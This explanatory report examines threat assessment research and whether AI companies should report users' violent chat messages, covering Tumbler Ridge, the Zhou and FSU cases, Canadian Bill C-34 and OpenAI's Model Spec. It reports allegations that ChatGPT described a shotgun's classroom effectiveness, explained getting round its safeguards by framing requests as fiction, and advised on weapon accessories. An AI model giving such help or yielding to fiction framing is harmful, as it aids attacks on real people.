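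Two U.S. Secret Service studies give more recent figures. *Protecting America's Schools* (2019) examines 41 attacks at American schools, with detailed information on 35 of the attackers. *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023) covers 180 people who carried out attacks between 2016 and 2020 that each hurt or killed at least three people. The researchers counted slightly different things, so the figures below are not strictly comparable.

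| Attackers | Signs given beforehand | Direct threats to the target | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 people who attacked or nearly attacked public figures | 63% made threats about the target, usually to people they knew | None of the 43 who attacked | Meloy and O'Toole |
| 30 adult mass murderers | 67% leaked their intent | 20% of those without psychosis, none of those with it | Meloy and O'Toole |
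| 34 adolescent mass murderers | 58% made threatening statements, usually to third parties | A majority | Meloy and O'Toole |
| 35 school attackers | 77% threatened the target or told others of their intent | Included in the 77% | U.S. Secret Service |
| 180 mass attackers | 66% made threatening or otherwise concerning statements | 23% | U.S. Secret Service |

Adults who committed mass violence seem to have talked about it to other people far more often than they warned their targets. Teenagers often did both. Of the 41 mass attackers who threatened the people they later attacked, only 16 said where they would attack and 14 said when. The Secret Service therefore advises communities not to wait for a threat that names a time and place.

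If the dispatcher's words stay private, Colin doesn't have to hear them, but she could still harm him. These figures suggest that private words can even be a better warning than words sent to the target. If she tells only her sister that she is going to run Colin over, she has no obvious reason to say it for effect, whereas an email to Colin could be an attempt to frighten him.

Charles Whitman gave such a warning in confidence in 1966, when he told a University of Texas psychiatrist in a single session that he had fantasised about "going up on the tower with a deer rifle and shooting people." Five months later he did so and killed 14 people. The psychiatrist had taken no action, and explained afterwards that other students commonly made similar remarks, which may well have been true. A statement can be an important clue in one case and still be common among people who never hurt anyone.

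Friends and relatives face the same difficulty without any training. In 23 of the 35 school cases, at least one person noticed a threat or other threatening behaviour, but nobody responded. Some classmates thought the attacker was joking, and others believed they had calmed him down enough that he would not act. An assistant could easily make the second mistake after a conversation that seems to have gone well, because a person can feel better and still keep her plan. In an earlier Secret Service study of school plots that failed, by contrast, 82 per cent were discovered because someone reported what they had heard.

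It isn't clear whether typing to an assistant counts as leakage. Meloy and O'Toole count diaries, including the notebook in which Sirhan Sirhan repeatedly wrote "RFK must die" before he killed Senator Robert Kennedy in 1968. Nobody learns anything from an unread diary, but they seem to care mainly that someone could have found it in time. A message typed to a chatbot would count by that standard, at least if the company can read it. However, the attackers in these studies were talking to people or writing on paper and websites. Researchers still need to find out whether violent people say the same things to chatbots, and how many harmless people do too.

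### Sorting threats in schools

Schools hear many angry remarks and can't reasonably expel every child who says "I'm going to kill you." In the early 2000s, the psychologist Dewey Cornell and colleagues at the University of Virginia developed what are now called the Comprehensive School Threat Assessment Guidelines for sorting these remarks. In 2013, Virginia became the first U.S. state to require threat assessment teams in its schools, and many of its schools use Cornell's method.

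The method depends on distinguishing transient threats from substantive ones. A transient threat is a joke or an expression of passing anger or frustration, made by a student with no lasting intention to hurt anyone. A substantive threat involves an intention to hurt someone that lasts beyond the argument. A team, typically including a school administrator, a counsellor or psychologist and a police officer, works through five steps.

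1. A member of the team interviews the student, the person threatened and any witnesses. The interviewer writes down the exact words and asks the student what they meant.
2. The team tries to resolve the threat as transient. If the student can explain the remark, take it back and make amends, the case can end there, perhaps with a punishment or some counselling.
3. If the team can't do this, it treats the threat as substantive. It protects and warns the intended victim and contacts the parents. A threat to hit or fight someone is "serious", while a threat to kill, rape or badly injure someone is "very serious".
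4. For a very serious threat, a mental health professional assesses the student, and a police officer looks for evidence of planning or weapons.
5. The team writes a safety plan, puts it into practice and keeps checking whether it works.

A threat is more likely to be substantive if the student has named a time and place, repeated the threat to several people, asked someone to help, or obtained a weapon. When the team is unsure, it should treat the threat as substantive.

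In this method, a threat to kill leads to a fuller investigation than a threat to punch, but the team considers severity only after it has asked whether the student meant the threat. If a boy screams that he will murder his friend over a football game, his case may end at the second step. If a girl calmly tells three people that she will slap a classmate after school on Friday, her case will continue past that step.

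Cornell designed the method for schools, but an assessor might also apply it to the dispatcher's sentence about waiting by Colin's car. Suppose the assessor asks her about it and she says, "God, no, I was furious. I'd never touch him." If nothing else contradicts her, the threat looks transient. If she has repeated the threat to two colleagues and has driven to the depot on her night off, the same sentence looks substantive.

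Cornell and colleagues have tested the guidelines several times. In a field trial published in 2004, 35 schools used them on 188 threats. The teams resolved 70 per cent of the threats as transient, and the schools expelled only three students. Principals reported afterwards that no student had carried out a threat. This is encouraging but proves little about whether the guidelines prevent violence, because hardly any of the students would have carried out their threats anyway.

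A randomised trial published in 2012 provides stronger evidence about how schools treat students. The researchers assigned 40 schools to use the guidelines or carry on as usual, and followed 201 students who had made threats. Compared with students in the other schools, those in schools that used the guidelines had about four times the odds of receiving counselling and about a third of the odds of a long suspension. The trial shows that schools can respond to threats less harshly if staff first find out what the student meant, but it was far too small to show whether the guidelines prevent attacks.

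The best test of how well teams sort threats came in 2018, when Cornell and colleagues analysed 1,865 cases from 785 Virginia schools. The odds that a student would try to carry out a threat were about 12 times as high if the team had classified it as serious (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 30), so the teams did much better than chance. However, the schools reported both the classification and the outcome, and a team that takes a threat seriously may watch the student more closely and notice more attempts. Cornell also designed the guidelines and led these studies, which is another reason to want independent tests.

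### Warning behaviours

Outside schools, many assessors use a list of eight warning behaviours that Meloy and colleagues proposed in 2012. These are recent changes in what a person does or says that may mean an attack is getting closer. Leakage and direct threats are both on the list.

In *Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners*, Almond, Zamany and colleagues (2026) tested the list on 257 adults in the United States and Canada who said they had threatened someone with violence between 2015 and 2020. In an online survey, 133 said they had later committed or attempted violence, and 124 said they had not. The table gives the share of each group that reported each behaviour.

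| Warning behaviour | What it means | Later violent | Not violent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Researching, planning or preparing an attack | 68% | 19% |
| Fixation | Intense preoccupation with a person or cause | 67% | 31% |
| Identification | Seeing oneself as a warrior, or identifying with earlier attackers | 62% | 16% |
| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, unrelated to the plan, that tests one's ability | 62% | 15% |
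| Energy burst | More frequent or varied activity concerning the target | 65% | 17% |
| Leakage | Telling a third party of an intent to do harm | 61% | 14% |
| Last resort | Growing desperation, with violence seeming the only way out | 61% | 19% |
| Direct threat | Threatening the target directly | 83% | 73% |

Direct threats were common in both groups and barely separated them, partly because the researchers sampled only people who had made some kind of threat. The other seven behaviours separated the groups much better. Violent people reported about five of the eight behaviours on average, and the others reported about two.

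When Almond and colleagues considered all the behaviours together, pathway behaviour, energy burst and novel aggression predicted violence best. Each raised the odds of violence roughly three to four times. Adding leakage to those three did not clearly improve the prediction. If this result holds up, preparation is a stronger sign than leakage, and leakage is mainly a reason to look for preparation.

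Other research on leakage is mixed. Almond and colleagues cite earlier comparisons, involving school shooters and terrorists, in which attackers leaked no more often than other worrying people. Studies of Islamist terrorists in Germany and of American "sovereign citizens", who reject the government's authority, did link leakage to violence. The common finding that most attackers leak is fairly well supported, but it's much less certain that leakage distinguishes attackers from other people who alarm their friends.

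The eight behaviours are also part of the TRAP-18 (Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol), which assessors use for people who might commit terrorism. Its other ten indicators are slower-moving characteristics, such as a personal grievance or a mental disorder. The behaviours are usually called "proximal", meaning close to a possible attack, and the characteristics "distal" (Deisinger, 2021, *Summary of Proximal & Distal Warning Behaviors*). Someone who shows only distal characteristics may need monitoring, while even one proximal behaviour is usually a reason to step in.

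An assessor using the TRAP-18 records which indicators are present but doesn't add them up to get a probability of attack. The TRAP-18 is a form of structured professional judgement, in which assessors look for the factors listed in a guide and then draw their own conclusion. Meloy and O'Toole prefer this to expert instinct, which has a poor record in research on predicting violence.

In a 2019 study, Meloy and colleagues compared terrorist attackers with other people who had worried the authorities. Four of the eight proximal behaviours were more common among the attackers: pathway behaviour, identification, energy burst and last resort. Direct threats were less common. But energy burst and novel aggression were associated with violence in one later study and with non-violence in another, so assessors should not treat all eight behaviours as equally well established.

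The TRAP-18 would suit the dispatcher's case poorly, because she has a grudge against one man and no political cause. An assessor might instead use the WAVR-21, a similar guide for violence at work. With either guide, her polite sentence about the back gate would probably attract more attention than "liar" or "coward", because it could be part of planning. But she might know his routine just because she works there.

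### Why the evidence is hard to use

Most of this research began with people who had already attacked someone. After Matti Saari killed ten people at his college in Finland in 2008, investigators learned that he had once told his half-sister, "Maybe I should go to my school and start shooting." She had thought he was joking. Investigators don't interview the relatives of students who make the same remark and never attack anyone. When investigators know that an attack happened, they also search harder for warning signs and are more likely to interpret ambiguous ones as threatening.

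A comparison group helps correct this. Classmates had bullied 28 of the 35 school attackers in the Secret Service study, but between a quarter and a third of all American students report being bullied, so it is a less useful sign than that count suggests. The Secret Service says that no profile of a school attacker exists. Meloy and O'Toole acknowledge that the studies of leakage they reviewed had no comparison groups and often used different definitions.

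Almond and colleagues did have a comparison group, but they relied on participants' memory and honesty. They recruited participants through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and excluded 88 of the original 345 for inconsistent answers about whom they had threatened. Of the 133 violent participants who remained, 24 reported an actual or attempted homicide. That number is startlingly high for an online survey paying $7.50, and it suggests that some of the remaining answers were careless or untrue. People whose argument ended in violence may also remember more warning signs than people whose argument did not.

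Serious attacks are rare, which makes them hard to predict even with a good method. In Almond and colleagues' sample, about half of the people became violent. Among all the people who type something furious about a manager, the share must be tiny, so a sign that works fairly well in the survey would mostly produce false positives in ordinary life, flagging harmless people as dangerous.

Assessors also see only the people someone has reported. In the 2018 Virginia study, about 30 per cent of the students assessed were Black, compared with just under a quarter of the state's pupils. About 35 per cent received special education services, compared with roughly one in eight pupils overall. Once a case reached a team, the student's race made no significant difference to whether the team called the threat serious. Any racial bias may therefore have come earlier, when a teacher or classmate decided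 whose remark to report, but the figures can't separate biased reporting from differences in behaviour.

Some attackers tell no one about their plans, so a system that examines only words would miss them. In 1927 Andrew Kehoe, a former member of the school board in Bath, Michigan, spent months planting explosives under the local school, where he did odd jobs. He killed 45 people. Meloy and O'Toole found no evidence that he had leaked his plan to anyone, but he had bought large amounts of explosives and set off test blasts on his farm. Neighbours heard the blasts, and he explained them away.

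### What an assessor can find out

Almond and colleagues recommend that assessors interview the person they are worried about and the people who see that person often. They also suggest checking police reports, other records, and the person's public posts, so that assessors can compare accounts. If the dispatcher says she has calmed down, her sister may agree, or may mention that she hasn't slept for a week and keeps driving past Colin's house.

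One of the school cases shows how much information a team can collect. Fifteen students reported a boy for making threats on a school bus, and seven of them wrote statements. The team interviewed the boy, his family, his classmates and his teachers, and learned that he had talked about his "dream of killing students". A police officer searched his home for weapons and found only paintball guns. The team rated him 4 on a scale from 1 (highest risk) to 5 (lowest), and he later carried out an attack. In another case, a team of only two people held no interviews with the student or his family outside a single meeting, and that student also became an attacker. Thorough work is better than careless work, but it doesn't guarantee the right answer.

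Access to weapons is one of the most important things to check, and it may come up without any hostile words. Lawyers for the family of the man accused of killing 23 people at a superstore in 2019 said that his mother had called the police weeks earlier, worried that he had bought a rifle. An officer asked whether he was suicidal or had made threats, and she said no. The officer told her that her son owned the gun legally. He or she did not ask for the son's name.

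An assistant can do very little of this. It hears one side of the story, from the dispatcher whose intentions are in doubt. It can ask her whether she has a weapon, but it can't search her car if she says no. It can't phone her sister or ask Colin whether she has followed him before. It usually can't check whether she has a history of violence or see how she behaves on Monday.

The assistant does have one advantage, because she may tell it things she tells nobody else. Over several weeks, her questions might change from "Why did he do this to me?" to "What time does he leave?" and "Which cameras cover the car park?" This shift from grievance to possible planning would matter even if her language became more polite. Fixation is harder to recognise. Someone who writes about Colin every night may be fixated in the assessor's sense or ruminating about a real injustice, and the two look much the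 same in a chat.

The assistant can also ask her what she meant, which is the first question in the Virginia guidelines. If she writes "I'll be waiting by your car on Thursday," it could reply, "Are you thinking about hurting him, or is this the anger talking?" Many people would answer honestly, and some would be relieved to be asked. A school team would then check the answer with other people, but the assistant has to decide what to say next based on her answer alone.

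## When should words typed to a chatbot be reported as a danger?

Unlike the assistant, the company that runs it can have staff read the dispatcher's conversations, close her account or call the police. A report would show her words to someone she never chose as a reader, so the company needs a good reason to make the report. It has to ask whether she is likely to hurt Colin. Whether he ever sees her letter has little bearing on the decision.

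### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a user who would later attack a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to Wall Street Journal reporting recounted in Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post*, the conversations contained graphic descriptions of gun violence, and several human reviewers urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the local authorities. The leaders decided against it and closed the account.

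O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's reasons in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. OpenAI had not found "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for telling the police, based on what it could see at the time.

The shooter opened a second account. In February 2026, about eight months after the ban, she killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five students and a teacher at the town's secondary school. She wounded more than two dozen other people. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it found the second account only after the shooter's name became public. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police.

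O'Leary's letter said OpenAI had already brought in mental health and behavioural experts to help with difficult cases, and had loosened its reporting criteria so that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new rules, she wrote, OpenAI would report the account it had banned in June. The company also promised to set up a direct contact with Canadian police, get better at catching banned users who return, direct people in distress to local services, and periodically review how readily its automated systems flag violence.

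Hindsight makes the original decision easy to condemn. O'Leary doesn't say how many other accounts with similar descriptions belonged to people who never hurt anyone, and without that number nobody outside OpenAI can tell how unusual this one looked. But the reviewers who wanted to call the police reached that view eight months before the attack, so hindsight can't explain their alarm.

The ban was a poor compromise. It punished the shooter for breaking the rules but had little effect on her, and it didn't alert anyone who could have checked on her.

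Later reports concern what ChatGPT itself wrote. According to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026), the magazine Mother Jones alleged that the chatbot had described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and explained how to get around its safeguards by calling the material fiction. The magazine did not describe its sources. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) covers a further allegation that ChatGPT gave advice on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories. If these reports are accurate, ChatGPT was helping, which is a separate problem from OpenAI's silence and could be fixed without fixing that silence, or the reverse.

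### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) describes how the company decides whether to notify the police about a user. Automated tools, including classifiers and blocklists, first scan what users write and do. When they flag something, a trained employee reviews it along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. The employee can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on. In a small number of cases, investigators then use structured criteria to assess the overall risk. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

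Most cases are never reported. OpenAI says it handles most violations, including violent ones, by acting only against the user, who can appeal a ban.

This is much closer to threat assessment than to a rule about wording. Dropping the need for a stated target, means and timing fits the Secret Service's advice not to wait for such details. The word "imminent" is harder to interpret. The Tumbler Ridge attack came eight months after the ban, which is not imminent in any ordinary sense, yet O'Leary says OpenAI would now report that account. Either the word is now used very loosely, or the reviewers saw something in June that seemed more urgent than the eight-month gap suggests.

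Harrison Dupré complains that OpenAI has said too little about how the system works, and that its April post never mentions Tumbler Ridge, even though reporters were already asking the company about seven new lawsuits from victims' families. Keeping some criteria secret is defensible, because someone planning an attack could use them to avoid attention. But the post also omits the number of people OpenAI reports, and that reason doesn't justify leaving it out.

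If the dispatcher's letter went through this process, "I hope it costs you everything" should never reach an investigator. "I'll be waiting by your car on Thursday" might reach a reviewer, who could see whether she spent the rest of the evening asking about car park cameras or how to file a complaint.

### Darren Zhou

OpenAI did report Zhou, the Florida man whose guilty plea came up in the discussion of written threats, to law enforcement. According to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a USA Today report, Zhou's girlfriend ended their six-month relationship in March 2026. She did it by phone because she feared his reaction. Zhou, then a financial analyst at Goldman Sachs, began telling ChatGPT about the breakup, his jealousy and his hope of getting her back.

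His messages soon turned to rape, murder and suicide. "I'm gonna kill her by the end of this month," he wrote. According to the arrest affidavit, as reported in CNN Chile's *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia* (2026), he also said he was tracking her schedule and had bought a rifle, a pistol, a shotgun and latex gloves.

In May, OpenAI made an emergency disclosure to the FBI, which passed two months of Zhou's messages to the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office. A deputy who read them saw rehearsal and planning rather than "vague emotional outbursts", according to the Palm Beach Post, as quoted in Berrien's *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats*. The deputy had only Zhou's half of the conversation, so could not tell whether ChatGPT had been calming Zhou down or encouraging him.

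The police then visited the woman and found that Zhou had been threatening her directly. She had blocked him, but he kept calling and texting from numbers generated by apps. Once, while she was inside her gym, he sent her a message containing only its name. She had saved screenshots, and detectives matched them to the chats. On 13 August he pleaded guilty to making written threats to kill, aggravated stalking and unlawful use of a communication device. Colton reports that the judge withheld a formal conviction, banned him from possessing weapons and gave him eight years of probation, the first two with a GPS ankle monitor.

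Zhou had harassed the woman directly, so his case doesn't show that private words alone are enough to convict someone or to identify someone dangerous. Her screenshots would have been alarming even if he had never opened ChatGPT. OpenAI's report led the police to her and gave them a reason to look at the screenshots.

The case also shows that a chat can be unreliable evidence of preparation. Zhou's lawyer said he did not own any guns. If so, some of the details that would most worry a reviewer were untrue, and a reviewer cannot check a purchase. Although the stalking was real, nobody can know whether Zhou would have attacked her if OpenAI had stayed silent.

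### The Florida State University investigation

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a 20-year-old student. Harrison Dupré describes chat logs obtained by the Florida Phoenix, a news site, in which Ikner asked ChatGPT whether the Oklahoma City bomber had been right and whether a shooting at the university would make the news. His last question before the killings was how to switch off his gun's safety. A victim's family says in a lawsuit that he also asked when the student union was busiest, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*.

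Any student might ask when the union is busy, and any new gun owner might ask about a safety catch. These questions look like preparation only when someone reads them together. A classifier that processed each message separately would probably pass most of them, since none contains a threat or an insult. The final question also came too late for human review to help.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI on 21 April 2026. Schneider (2026), in *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*, reports that prosecutors want to establish whether ChatGPT aided or abetted the shooting. They subpoenaed the company's policies and training materials on threats to harm others, and its policies on reporting crime. Florida also filed a civil suit on 1 June, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to the planning of shootings.

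OpenAI denies responsibility. It says ChatGPT gave factual answers that anyone could find in public sources and did not encourage anything illegal, and that the company shared information with the police on its own initiative.

The denial answers the prosecutors better than it answers the victim's family, who argue that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone that the police might be needed. A gun manual explains the safety catch to every reader, but its publisher has no record of one of them asking whether a shooting at his own university would make the news. The family still has to show that the earlier messages gave OpenAI enough to act on. Curious and morbid people also ask about bombers and news coverage, and the claims in an investigation or lawsuit are only allegations until a court rules on them.

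### What the law requires

In the United States, companies mostly decide for themselves whether to report. The Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, lets a provider give the authorities a user's messages in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. APPSO's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article on the Zhou case, points out that the law does not require the provider to do so.

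Companies use that freedom in similar ways. Anthropic followed much the same steps as OpenAI before reporting Carli Heller, the Florida woman who said she used Claude as a diary. Google's general policy on government requests allows it to disclose data if it reasonably believes this could prevent a death or serious physical harm. Meta's guidelines for police have a comparable rule on imminent danger. Users can learn from policies like these that a company may report them, but they can learn very little about what would make it do so.

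Therapists in many American states have a stricter duty. In 1969 a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. Campus police briefly detained him, nobody warned her, and he killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's highest court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may mean warning her or telling the police. But a therapist usually knows the patient and can ask to see him again the next day, while OpenAI's reviewers read the conversations of strangers.

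After Tumbler Ridge, Canada's government came under pressure to make companies report dangerous users. Bill C-34, which it introduced in June 2026, would not require such reports. According to the text published by the Parliament of Canada, a new Digital Safety Commission would issue advisory guidelines on when a company "should notify" the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The danger need not be imminent, so the commission could recommend reports that OpenAI's published rule would not call for. The bill also states that companies do not have to search for harmful content.

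The bill relies more on disclosure. Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor who supports that approach, explains that each company would have to publish the criteria it uses, "if any", for deciding when to notify the police. According to *Bill C-34*, a guide by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, each company would also have to publish how often it notifies them. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the bill couldn't come soon enough but fell short of what the province had wanted. The bill was still before Parliament in October 2026, when the justice minister tabled a statement listing protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill affects (Department of Justice Canada, *Bill C-34*, 2026).

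Some critics think that C-34 will lead to mass reporting anyway. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* notes that a separate section would make chatbot services refer users who express an intention to harm themselves or others to suitable "crisis intervention" services, which it argues could include the police. Penalties could reach 10 million dollars or 3 per cent of global revenue, whichever is greater, according to DLA Piper (2026). Ignoring a guideline would not by itself break the law, but a cautious legal department might well decide that an unnecessary report is less risky for the company than a missed one.

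### The arithmetic of false alarms

Any company that tries to find future attackers among its users has to deal with how few there are. OpenAI said that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, according to The Record's *Florida investigates OpenAI for role ChatGPT may have played in deadly shooting*. Suppose that 90 of 900 million users are planning an attack, and that an automated detector catches 90 per cent of planners and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. All of these figures except the number of users are invented.

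The detector finds 81 of the 90 planners. It also flags 0.1 per cent of the 900 million harmless users, or about 900,000 people, so only about one flagged user in 11,000 is planning anything. If OpenAI reported every flagged user, the police would have to visit all of them to find the 81 planners, and would probably stop reading the reports.

Making the detector more sensitive could make this worse. Suppose a new version caught all 90 planners but wrongly flagged 1 per cent of other users. It would find nine more planners, but it would also wrongly flag about 8.1 million more users.

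Human review changes the result a great deal. The table adds a reviewer and an investigator, again with invented rates.

| Stage | Planners still in the process | Harmless users still in the process | Share who are planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector catches 90% of planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of others | 81 | About 900,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| Reviewer keeps 90% of planners and dismisses 99.9% of others | 73 | 900 | 1 in 13 |
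| Investigator keeps 90% of planners and dismisses 95% of others | 66 | 45 | 3 in 5 |

Most of the people OpenAI ends up reporting are planning an attack. But the process misses 24 of the 90 planners, 15 of them because a human reviewer dismissed the case. At five minutes a case, the first round of review would also take 75,000 hours a week, the work of nearly 1,900 full-time employees.

The outcome depends heavily on how good the reviewers are. If they dismiss 99 per cent of harmless cases instead of 99.9 per cent, the investigators report 450 harmless people along with the 66 planners, so only about one report in eight is correct. And 99.9 per cent is probably too generous, because reviewers read the same text that misled the detector, and the harmless conversations that reach them are the ones that most resemble real plans.

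Human reviewers can also miss a real danger. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) covers a case in which a woman alleges that human reviewers restored her stalker's account after the automated system had flagged it.

The calculation is a strong argument against automatic reporting. It applies much less to Tumbler Ridge, where the detector had already worked and several people had read the conversations and wanted to call the police. At that stage, the account should be compared with others that alarmed trained reviewers just as much, and the share of real planners among those could be quite high. OpenAI is in the best position to calculate that share.

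### Should the threshold be lower?

People who want companies to report more readily can point out that the police can find out things OpenAI can't. An officer can check for registered guns and earlier complaints, talk to the family and, as in Zhou's case, discover that the target has been receiving threats for weeks. A company that keeps an alarming conversation to itself is like students who noticed a threat from a classmate who went on to attack their school, and said nothing.

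They can also say that wrongly dismissing the dispatcher's words is a much worse mistake than wrongly reporting them. Colin may die if the reviewer misses a real threat, whereas a mistaken report means the dispatcher has an unpleasant conversation with a police officer.

But a wrong report can do more damage than that. Officers told that someone owns three guns will arrive expecting to face them, even if the person made them up, as Zhou may have. Heller is facing a felony charge over a diary entry. The best evidence on how often such alarms are wrong comes from schools that monitor pupils' accounts. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that one Kansas school district had received about 1,200 alerts from the monitoring company Gaggle in ten months, and that school officials judged almost two-thirds of them non-issues. Those alerts covered more than violence, so the rate for threats typed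 to a chatbot could be different, but they came from a system that already included human review.

Reporting also raises a privacy objection, even when no one gets a visit. To report more users, a company has to read more conversations, mostly from people who have done nothing wrong. Canada dropped an earlier online harms plan partly because critics said it would make platforms watch users and rush reports to the police, and in March Geist (2026) warned that applying online harms law to chatbots would revive it. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, proposes a compromise in which any duty to report covers only what a company comes across in the normal course of business, with no duty to go looking. This protects less than it seems to, because OpenAI already scans conversations for violence as part of its normal business.

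The third objection is that people will stop confiding. Jonathon Penney found in *Chilling Effects* (2016) that fewer people read Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of government surveillance in 2013. Therapy is a closer comparison. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), Griffin Edwards compared American states that adopted duties like the one in *Tarasoff* at different times, and estimated that mandatory duties to warn raised homicides by 5 per cent. Dangerous patients may have avoided therapists or hidden their plans, and therapists may have become reluctant to treat them.

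If that estimate is right, a law meant to save lives led to some deaths. But it comes from a single study, and the states that adopted these duties may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their murder rates. Society may also lose less when someone stops confiding in a chatbot than in a therapist. Therapy can treat a violent person over months, while the trials of chatbots found that anger fell modestly right after a conversation. Society would still lose the warning, though, because a man who knows that OpenAI reports threats can describe his plan to a model running on his own computer, where no one will see it.

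Neither side has good data on chatbots themselves, but the evidence is stronger against reporting people because of an automated flag than against reporting them when several trained reviewers agree they are dangerous. Lowering the threshold for cases where reviewers agree would affect far fewer people than lowering it for automated flags. It would probably have brought police to the shooter's home in 2025, though nobody can say whether they would have found enough to stop her.

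A company also has options between staying silent and calling the police. An assistant could ask the dispatcher what she meant, as a school threat assessment team would, and a reviewer could read her answer before deciding anything else. In its April post, OpenAI said it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact, whom the company would notify if the user seemed to need support. A sister checking on the dispatcher would frighten her less than a police officer would, and would know her better. But a user planning an attack has a strong reason not to name a contact.

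C-34 would show how many users each company reports to the police, but not how many of those users were dangerous. To find that out, the police would have to tell the companies what they found when they followed up on each report, and someone would have to track the users whom reviewers decided not to report.

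## What do AI companies' published rules tell assistants to do?

The reply the dispatcher gets usually depends on how the assistant's maker has trained it to behave. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a long document describing the behaviour they want. OpenAI's Model Spec consists mainly of rules, ranked by who can override them, while Anthropic's constitution for Claude mainly describes considerations for Claude to weigh. Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as described.

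### Hateful content and personal abuse

In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gave each rule a level of authority. Neither users nor the companies that build products on OpenAI's models can override a root-level rule, but a user can switch off a user-level rule by asking. The ban on hateful content about protected groups is root-level, while the rule against abusing individuals is user-level.

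OpenAI's ban on hateful language covers slurs, insults and any language that demeans or dehumanises a protected group. It exempts critical, analytical or educational material that doesn't endorse the hatred. In an example under a related rule on extremism, a user asks for propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites" and for an explanation of why it is harmful. The approved answer quotes an antisemitic leaflet from the 1930s and explains how the word dehumanises people. The rejected answer quotes the same line and adds only that it was a common slogan. Both answers go to the same user and differ in what they say about the quotation.

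The ban has no exception for private use. If the dispatcher asks for a letter containing a slur about disabled people and promises to burn it, the ban applies just as it would to a billboard. This is surface-form assessment with an exception for purpose.

The rule against gratuitous abuse of individuals is looser because a user can ask for an exception, but OpenAI's examples don't quite cover the dispatcher's request. The user with the slow-typing coworker never asked for jokes about him, and the balding professor asked for jokes about himself. The dispatcher would be asking for abuse of someone else, who hasn't agreed to it. Read literally, the rule allows this whether or not Colin Marsh will ever see the result.

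In another example, a user who enjoys taunting a boy at school for being gay asks for new ideas, and the model should decline to write taunts about the boy's identity. If the user wanted to mock the boy's shoes instead, the boy would still hear the taunts, but the ban would not apply because shoes are not a protected trait. The model would then have to base a refusal on the word "gratuitous" or on some other rule against helping with harassment.

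OpenAI's rule on political persuasion depends on the audience. The model may write a persuasive speech for the general public, but not a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. It should even decline when a man asks for political arguments tailored to change his own mind, because anyone could pretend to be the person they want to manipulate. A user who promises to keep a cruel letter in a drawer could also be lying, but OpenAI's rule on personal abuse has no similar safeguard. The persuasion rule doesn't cover a letter that plays on Colin's insecurities about his job, because that letter isn't political.

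### Text the user already has

OpenAI's exception for editing text that the user supplies extends to hateful content, which leaves a large gap in the root-level ban. A model that must not write the slur for the dispatcher may still fix the spelling in a letter where she has already used it, but it must not add new abuse or fill in missing parts.

OpenAI's argument that a changed copy adds little risk is fairly convincing for spelling, but less so for translation, which the exception also covers. A translation would give the dispatcher no new material, but if Colin read only Polish, an abusive letter in English would mean little to him until a model translated it. OpenAI also notes, correctly, that many other tools can translate, but this shows only that refusing might not help Colin much.

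The exception covers information, not actions, so it doesn't allow an agent to do something forbidden just because the user wrote the text.

### Stated and unstated intent

In OpenAI's approved reply to "I want to shoot someone," the assistant suggests finding support but doesn't ask whom the user is angry with or whether they mean it. A threat assessor would want to know both.

In the same part of the Model Spec, OpenAI told its models never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. If the intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the request, the model should assume the best and help. If a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, the model should calculate it, but if another user asks for the same volume to make sure of buying enough explosives, the model should refuse. OpenAI marks asking the first user "do you intend to actually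 build the bomb?" as a violation.

OpenAI doesn't explain this rule. A likely reason is that dangerous people would lie, while harmless ones would feel accused. The rule appears in a passage on illicit behaviour, so it isn't clear whether it also stops a model from asking the dispatcher "Are you going to send this?" before deciding whether to write the insults. It would not stop the model from asking this to choose the right tone. It also doesn't seem to stop the model from asking a question out of concern, such as whether she is thinking of hurting Colin, when she hasn't requested anything.

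If a user volunteers her intent, OpenAI's model has to take it into account. "Which cameras cover the car park?" is an ordinary question from someone who works there. But if she has just written that she is going to attack Colin there, the model should refuse to answer, because OpenAI regards helping as an implicit endorsement of the plan. In this case, OpenAI is judging language by what will probably follow.

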